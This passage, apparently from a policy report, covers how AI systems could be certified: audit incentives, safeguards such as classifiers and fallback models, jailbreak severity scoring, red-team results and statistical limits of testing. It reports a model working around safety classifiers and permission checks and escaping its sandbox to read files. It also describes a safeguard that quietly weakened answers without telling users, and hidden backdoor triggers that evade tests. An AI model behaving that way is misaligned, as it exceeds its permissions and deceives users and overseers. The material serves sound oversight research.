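TRUSTe's seal, by contrast, was more common among untrustworthy sites (0.38%) than among trustworthy ones (about 0.17%). For a visitor who knew these figures, seeing the seal would have lowered the estimated chance that a site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%.

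Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, so untrustworthy sites could easily get the seal and profit from the confidence it gave visitors. He does not claim that the seal made sites worse. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. Its early members were reputable, which gave the seal a good name that later applicants could exploit. By SiteAdvisor's later tests, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of those certified in January 2006.

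TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also said its standard was informed choice about the use of personal data, which is different from what SiteAdvisor measured. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules, so even on TRUSTe's account, the seal certified less than many visitors assumed. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, defended its tests as closer to what visitors care about.

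The Better Business Bureau, a long-established organisation for business self-regulation, ran a competing seal called BBBOnLine. It examined applicants in more detail and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy, but that is too few sites to establish that the seal was informative, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate pointed slightly the other way. The stricter examination also led to a backlog, and BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy certificates before closing the programme to new applicants.

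Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body for AI. If its members funded it through a general levy, it would not lose income when it refused a certificate, so it would avoid TRUSTe's worst incentive. But its members would all still benefit from a standard that they could meet and new competitors could not, which is the danger Friedman saw in letting a trade control its own rules.

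### Boeing as its own examiner

Regulators sometimes delegate certification to the manufacturer because it knows the product best. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, do part of this work on its behalf. In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. The software relied on one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

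The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that was too close to the company. Democratic staff wrote the report, so it gives one party's view, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

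According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee documented several cases in which authorised representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Boeing employed these representatives, although in one sense they worked for the FAA. In some of the cases, a representative raised a concern within Boeing in 2016 but did not pass it on to the FAA, and the design did not change enough.

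Boeing also withheld the result of a test in which one of its pilots took about ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with a catastrophic outcome. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the result, and the committee's staff argued that one should have. An AI certifier could adopt such a rule and require applicants to hand over the results of every test they ran, including those the system failed.

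Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took that as proof that the regulations were flawed. An independent examiner might have pressed Boeing harder, but could still have passed the aircraft if they accepted the four-second assumption.

### When a developer fails its own model

Self-assessment, the European procedure for most high-risk AI, goes further than the FAA's delegation because no official has to approve the result. A developer might test its next model a few weeks before launch, find that it does not reliably stay within its authorised scope (what it has permission to do), and cancel the release.

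A developer that failed its own model would answer the simplest objection to self-assessment, that no company will ever do so. It would also have found the fault before release, when an outside examiner might not have had access to the model.

But a single refusal doesn't show how many unsafe models a developer approves. In Gujarat, the researchers had to repeat readings that auditors had reported as compliant to estimate how many were false. For AI, outsiders would have to retest models that the developer had decided to release. The developer also chooses the tests and the pass mark, and can change either for the next model.

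A model that oversteps its permissions harms the customers who pay for it, so the developer has a commercial reason to restrain it. That reason is weaker when the likely victims are strangers, and Friedman's case for licensing is strongest for that kind of harm.

The actual record of developers is less encouraging, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a set of proposals from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It charges that in two years each of the three leading developers retreated from its own safety commitments or found a way around them. ARI campaigns for binding rules and gives no details of these cases there, but it points out that no outside standard prevented the developers from doing this. Without such a standard, the developer in the example would be free to release its faulty model instead.

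### California's rules for auditors

California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq. One of them, AB 1405, applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out such an audit in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency.

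Registered auditors must keep their reports for ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or take a client when a financial or other interest would likely impair their objectivity. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the client company within the past 12 months. The agency can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules. AB 1405 therefore goes beyond Friedman's registration and works as a light form of licensing, though for auditors and not for AI systems.

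SB 813 adds a voluntary credential. An auditor that demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks can apply to the same agency to become an "independent verification organisation". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending organisations that take account of false statements, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

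Neither law requires developers to have an audit. The incentive comes from the courts, as in Scherer's scheme, but it is much weaker. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under an SB 813 standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq reads this as a possible advantage for the developer but notes that the exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also help the person suing, because AB 1405 requires reports to set out remedies for any deficiencies, and a developer that ignored them would have to explain why. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier draft that might have gone further and created a legal presumption protecting the developers of certified models. Such a presumption would have made a lenient certificate far more valuable.

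California's arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one. The ban on paying by result stops a developer from directly rewarding a favourable audit, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can choose another next time. An auditor that wants to be hired again therefore still has the same reason to be lenient. SB 813 contains no random assignment, central fund or programme of repeat tests.

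An auditor can also depend on its client for things other than fees. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates such models, investigated the incident. A news report on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page says the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI provided the credits free. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The free credits may not have influenced the findings, but an investigator that cannot afford the work without them needs the company's goodwill. The agency will have to decide whether that kind of help counts as operational dependence, which it must consider under SB 813.

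Newsom then sped up the work by signing Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September. The agency must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. The register of auditors is also due in 2027, though Mondaq gives the deadline as May in one place and December in another. The order also calls for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing verification organisations inside frontier companies to check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. On-site auditors would see much more than the documents a company chooses to share, but they could also grow close to the people they work beside, as critics said happened with the FAA and Boeing.

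Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315. ARI groups it with the California and New York laws and argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. An auditor's confirmation that a company follows its own plan is worth little if the plan is weak.

### What a state agency can afford

A state agency doesn't have to please clients, but it needs enough funding to do its work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily before release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too little to assess models systematically. He reports that people across the political spectrum agree CAISI has too few staff, and he calls for at least $100 million a year. At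 the price of METR's credits, CAISI's present budget would cover the computing for about 37 such investigations, with nothing left for salaries.

Even with more money, a government certifier could still be too slow, because developers release new models every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years over a decision. However, CAISI can use classified information, for example about how foreign hackers work, more easily than a private firm could.

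Sexton considers having models certified by either a stronger CAISI or federally licensed private verification organisations. He warns that the private organisations could become rubber stamps, because developers would pay them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, takes the private route. A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model. A whitelist requires someone to decide, before release, whether each model should reach the public. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to make that decision.

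ARI proposes that the government provide assurance itself at first, because there is no independent private market for it yet, and gradually hand the work to approved firms as a market develops. The government would keep the power to act if those firms failed. This avoids relying on inexperienced private auditors, but it gives CAISI the most work at the start, when it has the least capacity.

The Gujarat design could reduce that load. CAISI could assign private auditors to developers, pay them from a fund that all developers contributed to, and have other experts repeat a random sample of the tests. If the auditors examined 40 models a year, repeating one in five would mean eight further examinations, compared with 40 if CAISI did them all itself. The engineers who repeated the readings in Gujarat came from colleges that never competed with the auditors for the plants' business. Universities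 could repeat the AI tests if developers had to give them the same access to the models as the auditors had.

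## Behavioural constraints built into the model

A certifier needs a standard that specifies which safeguards an AI system must have. For a language model, the certifier could ask for five: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen its traffic, a weaker model that takes over risky requests, limits on its tools, and monitoring of its records. A system can have all five and still be unsafe, so the certifier has to know what each one acts on and how it fails.

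### Refusals and written rules

Developers build refusals into a model's weights by fine-tuning it after the main training until it tends to decline harmful requests and answer ordinary ones. Anthropic bases this training for its Claude models on a written "constitution" that describes the values Claude should follow. Companies also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. They can change it at any time without retraining the model.

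A system prompt can greatly reduce how often a model responds harmfully. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test of single harmful requests in seven languages. The model's responses were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the one Anthropic uses on its own website, so the share of harmful responses fell from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 200. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

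A vendor that connects its software to the model doesn't get the website's instructions and has to write its own. The certifier of the hospital agent should therefore record the system prompt of version 3.1 and test the agent with that prompt.

Refusals fail because the model has to judge a request from its wording, which the user controls. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted. In long conversations, it sometimes agreed to something it had refused earlier.

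### Constraints around the model

Safety classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the version released in June, describes two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal computations, checks every conversation for signs of hacking. If it flags one, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers.

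Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. They can also react late, because a long task may look innocent at the start. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a hacking benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 steps.

With fallback, a request that a classifier flags goes to a weaker model instead of being refused. Fable 5 sends certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest of these requests. The user still gets an answer, so wrongly flagging a request does less harm. But fallback does nothing about requests that the classifier misses.

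Fallback can also change which model a certified product uses. Suppose the hospital agent runs on Fable 5 and has to write a discharge letter for a patient with a rare infection. If the biology classifier flags the letter, Opus 4.8 may write it instead, although the certifier tested the agent only with Fable 5. If the agent connects to Fable 5 directly and its developer has not set up a fallback, the agent gets a refusal instead of a letter. The certifier would need to test both cases.

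One of Fable 5's safeguards was originally invisible to users. According to the launch version of the system card, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), Fable 5 would give less effective help with building rival frontier models and would not tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and switched to a visible fallback two days after the launch. An examiner who doesn't know about such a safeguard can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best, so a standard should require developers to disclose all such safeguards.

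Limits on tools restrict what an agent can do. The hospitals' gateway, for example, could let the agent propose a change of medication but give it no command to alter a prescription. This limit is the most dependable of the five because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but it does rely on the software that enforces it. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that the model behind Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. Anthropic judged that these workarounds served the user's task. During external testing, the model also used a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity.

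Monitoring after the fact can reveal misuse spread over many conversations, none of which looks harmful alone. However, it comes too late to prevent the first harm, and it needs stored records. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which a hospital might not be free to do. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system that will keep the records in storage controlled by the customer. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which leaves little to monitor afterwards.

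### One model under two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. The two models have the same weights, but Anthropic removed some of the safeguards from Mythos 5 so that the partners could use its hacking skills for defence.

The safeguards make a large difference to what a user can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to write working exploits, meaning programs that take advantage of a flaw, for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Because Fable 5 passes such requests to Opus 4.8, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives a hacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does. If the classifiers fail, however, the user has access to the model that succeeded in 88.4% of attempts.

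A certificate that identified only the weights would therefore cover both products, including the one that Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release. The certificate also has to name the classifiers, their settings, the fallback model and the system prompt, and be updated when any of these change. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards at least three times in the first two months. It replaced the hidden safeguard on 11 June, added a new hacking classifier at the end of June, and relaxed the biology safeguards on 7 August, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The name and, as far as Anthropic has disclosed, the weights stayed the same.

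A full examination for every such change would leave known holes open for weeks. Developers could instead be free to tighten safeguards immediately but need to pass a short check before loosening them. Tighter safeguards can also cause harm, though. If a new biology classifier stopped the hospital agent from writing letters about infections, the wards would need to know before the evening's discharges. Developers should therefore have to notify the certifier and the customers whether they tighten or loosen safeguards.

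### Four categories of request

Much of the work of hacking is the same for attackers and defenders. A company that wants to fix the flaws in its software must first find them, and so must a criminal. Anthropic therefore trains Fable 5's hacking classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

- Prohibited use helps attackers far more than defenders, or could do very great harm. Examples are writing ransomware and sabotaging a power station. The classifiers should block all of it.
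- High-risk dual use is ordinary work for security professionals but closely resembles an attack, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. The classifiers should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users.
- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence. It includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic means to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
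- Benign use includes writing secure code, installing patches and analysing malicious software. The classifiers should let it through, and any block is probably a mistake.

The boundaries between risk categories depend partly on facts outside the request. An attempt to break into a system is a legitimate penetration test if the owner has agreed to it, but a classifier usually can't verify that. Anthropic also puts a search for software flaws in the high-risk category only if other widely available models could not find those flaws. When a competitor releases a better model, some searches move into the low-risk category even though neither Fable 5 nor the request has changed. A certifier who adopted these categories would have to keep checking what other models can do.

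### The safety margin

Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users, so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

An invented example shows what the margin does. A classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, with higher scores for requests that look more harmful. The developer tests it on 950 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones. The last two columns show what happens if the developer blocks every request with a score in that row or higher.

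| Score | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 60–79 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 40–59 | 40 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| 20–39 | 90 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| 0–19 | 800 | 1 | 0 | 950 |

With a threshold of 60, the classifier misses 8 harmful requests and blocks 20 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 40 catches 5 more harmful requests and blocks 40 more harmless ones, or 8 for each additional harmful request caught. Lowering it again to 20 catches 2 more and blocks another 90, or 45 for each. The developer would have to block every request to catch the one remaining harmful request.

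The number of harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one also depends on how common harmful requests are. If they were a hundred times rarer than the 5% in this example, lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 would block about 800 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. A lower threshold can still be worthwhile if the harm is severe enough.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that separates the two groups better. A certifier should therefore ask for both error rates at the threshold in use, much as the Chinese standard tests for both wrongful and missed refusals.

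Error rates also depend on what the developer counts as an error. Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, partly because its policy now allows users to search source code for flaws, which Fable 5's classifiers often blocked. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users, because attackers use that technique more often. A lower error rate may therefore reflect a better classifier, a looser policy or both. A certifier can tell which only by scoring both versions against the same policy.

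### Which jailbreaks matter

Every developer should expect some jailbreaks, so a certifier needs to decide which ones justify withdrawing a certificate. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that is probably harmless and is blocked only as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them.

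Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report led the US government to impose export controls, which lasted 18 days and made Anthropic suspend both models. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It concluded that the jailbreak was minor, but still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and also flags harmless requests more often.

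Anthropic's comparison is relevant because a jailbreak that provides only what a free tool already offers adds little danger. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the conclusion. It also placed exploit development under high-risk dual use in the categories it published after the models returned, so the demonstration code is harder to describe as routine defensive work than the list of flaws is.

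To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for output as good as an expert's, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
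- Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. It is highest for a published jailbreak and zero for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential.

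The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: none, low, medium, high or critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated "none". Otherwise, reviewers can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak has revealed a grave flaw in widely used software.

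Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had been the first to find the flaw, which became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate as "none", because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon findings, they would also score little or nothing for capability gain.

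A certifier could set a response for each severity level. It might require a fix in the next update for a low rating and suspend the certificate at once for a critical one. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe class. But the scale measures capability gain against other available models, so every developer's jailbreaks look less serious as models across the industry become more dangerous. The scale also needs an independent scorer, for the same reason that the Gujarat plants should not have paid their own auditors.

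The scale covers only hacking, so medicine needs a severity scale of its own. The jailbreak that the nurse found in the hospital agent revealed another patient's history but gave nobody new hacking skills. It would score zero for capability gain and rate as "none", although the hospital network would want the certificate suspended that day.

### How well the safeguards hold

Jailbreaking the leading models has become much harder since 2024. In May of that year, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found four widely used chatbots highly vulnerable to basic jailbreak attempts (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*). By December 2025, the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to UKTN (2025). Computer Weekly says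 the change took place over several generations of models. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attack team, attributes the gains to the effort developers put into safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he reports that models' scores on capability tests explained less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. His team needed about five hours to obtain help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A certifier therefore can't infer a model's resistance from its capability, or its safety in one field from its safety in another.

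The 2026 models have also given way. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Anthropic had outsiders attack the hacking safeguards of Fable 5 before its release in June, and those of Fable 5.1 before September:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
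| AISI, June | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then parts of longer tasks, but no reliable completion |
| Public bug bounty, June | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty, June | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
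| Trajectory Labs, June | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one approach to the launch version | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
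| Gray Swan, September | Fable 5.1 | An automated attacker with 200 questions | Useful answers to 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones |

AISI's result is the most informative because AISI is a government body and tested the final launch version. Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They withstood this for long tasks but not for single questions. AISI worked in a short period with methods it had to adapt, and it warned that the times it recorded don't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

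Quartz (2026) repeats Anthropic's statement that thousands of hours of testing before launch produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic defines "universal" as unlocking most or all hacking tasks, so AISI's jailbreak, which worked on single questions in several areas of hacking, didn't count. A certificate that relied on the term would need to define it.

The bug bounties are weaker evidence than they appear, because participants couldn't use highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. Anthropic's automated attacker could do both. It completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards.

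The September test by Trajectory Labs exposed a problem that no safeguard on a single model can solve. In four sessions the testers obtained a working exploit, but each time a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done the same without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern about models that are dangerous only in combination still applies.

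Other evidence is less detailed. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both resisted most attacks, but the remaining weakness was larger than the overall averages suggested. After the Amazon report, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but gives no figures for testing hours or success rates. OpenAI similarly describes GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, as significantly more robust than its predecessor.

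No applicant could meet a standard that required a jailbreak-proof model. A certifier could instead set a minimum effort for jailbreaking the model. For example, the model could pass if a team of experts with full access failed to complete a set of harmful tasks within ten days. But once a jailbreak is published, anyone can copy it without repeating that effort, so the standard should also set a deadline for fixing published jailbreaks.

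### When anyone can download the weights

A developer can fix a jailbreak in a closed model because every request passes through its servers, but it loses that control when it releases the weights. The classifiers, the fallback and the monitoring are separate programs, and a person who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. Refusals come with the weights, but further fine-tuning can remove them. Davies found that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, even without fine-tuning. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't recall the old one or force anyone to switch.

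Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would likewise have Mythos 5 without any of the safeguards on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic admits that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities.

Researchers have tried to make constraints survive fine-tuning, in one approach by training the model so that later attempts to restore a harmful ability fail. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. A method may therefore look durable only because its inventors tried too few attacks.

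Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several fairly small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, over ten times as much as with earlier methods, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with the request, for example through a search tool. Filtering may also be less suitable for hacking knowledge, because defenders need much of it too.

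For most open-weight models, the certifier has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. It should therefore fine-tune the refusals away, test the resulting model and base its decision on those tests. A company that wanted to publish the weights of Fable 5 would in effect be applying to certify Mythos 5.

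## What tests and proofs can show

A certifier who declares an AI system safe makes a claim about millions of future uses, usually based on a few thousand tests. Statistics limits how strong that claim can be, and even the limited claim depends on conditions that AI systems often fail to meet. This is one reason some researchers want mathematical proof instead.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose an agent fails at each task with probability p, and its failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it completes n test tasks without failing is then

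(1 − p)ⁿ

The certifier doesn't know p but can calculate which values would make a clean result unlikely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A system that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing, so 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. If the system fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

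Of the two private firms that competed to examine agents for the hospitals, the strict one ran 5,000 test letters and the lenient one ran 200. If no letter failed, the strict firm's test would put the failure rate below 0.06%, or 1 letter in about 1,670, while the lenient firm's would only put it below 1.5%. If the twelve hospitals together send 1,200 letters a day, the strict firm's limit allows about 5 faulty letters a week and the lenient firm's about 126.

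Testing for rarer failures takes many more trials. Bounding p at one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If 1.2 billion people each used a chatbot once a week, that rate would still allow 1,200 failures a week. This might be acceptable if the failures were wrong train times, but not if they were usable instructions for a nerve agent.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-task test. If the vendor submits ten slightly altered but equally faulty versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The certifier therefore has to know about every attempt, including those made with other certifiers.

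### Where the bound breaks down

Test cases are often near copies of each other. If the strict firm made its 5,000 letters by varying 50 patient records, and the agent's faults depend mostly on the record, the firm has run closer to 50 independent trials than 5,000. The bound would then be 6%.

The test cases must also resemble the work that follows. The examiner tested version 3.1 on letters from adult wards, so the result doesn't apply to children's doses and may not hold if the layout of patient records changes. Even small differences can change a model's behaviour. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites earlier research in which minor changes to the form of a request, without changing its meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%.

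The bound does not hold when attackers choose the inputs. Suppose the sentence that made version 3.1 disclose another patient's history appears by chance in one letter in a billion. Three million random test letters would almost certainly miss it, and it would rarely matter in ordinary use. But an attacker who learns the sentence can put it in every letter. A standard for jailbreaks therefore has to measure the effort an attacker needs rather than the share of random requests that succeed.

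Someone with access to a model's training could plant a hidden trigger, teaching the model to behave well unless a particular input appears. Random tests would almost never include that input, so the model could pass any number of them. To rule out a trigger, a certifier would need other evidence, such as records of who trained the model and on what data.

### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl object that the EU AI Act and similar rules elsewhere require safety without defining how much failure is acceptable. They propose a certificate that includes a numerical limit on failure, and a two-stage method that separates the political decision from the technical one.

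In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it, ε. Aviation already has such a rate for critical functions such as flight control, which may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Engineers cannot calculate δ, because it depends on how much harm people will tolerate in exchange for the benefits. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which a government sets knowing that some drivers who obey it will still crash.

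In the second stage, the developer estimates the actual failure rate with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. They work on classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories and give a confidence score for each category. For a photograph that the classifier correctly labels "pedestrian", the procedure is as follows:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the photograph within the range ε, for example with glare or noise.
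2. Record the highest confidence that the classifier gives to any wrong category for each copy.
3. Check that these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescale them if they don't.
4. Calculate from the curve how often a wrong category would score high enough to cause an error.

RoMA does this for one photograph. gRoMA repeats it for many, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ. The examiner needs the model's confidence scores but not its weights, and can repeat the procedure after every update.

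Assuming a bell curve greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the wrong-category scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and an error requires a score of 0.50. That is five standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed score exceeds that level about once in 3.5 million draws. A thousand altered copies might be enough to estimate the curve, while the 3/n rule would require over ten million trials without an error to support the same figure. Nobody has observed an error in this example, so the estimate depends on the scores following the curve far beyond the range of the sample.

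Levy and Perl illustrate their method with a car's emergency braking system, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. They set δ at the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among the conditions the camera will meet:

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here εᵢ is one condition, such as glare, and ωᵢ is how often the car encounters it. They treat sensor noise as constant (ω = 1) but give no figures for the other weights or for the failures allowed in each condition, so the rest of the budget below is invented.

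| Condition | Share of driving hours | Failures allowed per billion hours in that condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All driving | | | 1.0 |

A developer can use a budget like this to decide what to improve. If the network fails too often in glare, the developer can retrain it on images with glare and test it again in that condition.

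Levy and Perl report no measurements from a real braking system, and their method may be unable to show that a system meets the billion-hour target. gRoMA calculates its margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that makes few assumptions about the data and therefore gives wide margins. At 99% confidence, a margin of one in a billion requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. A computer that checked a million images a second would need more than 70,000 years to process them. Even a plain count of failures would require about 4.6 billion independent clean images, and the network would have to label every one correctly.

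The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from easier problems. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. But an error of even a tenth of a percentage point is a million times larger than one in a billion.

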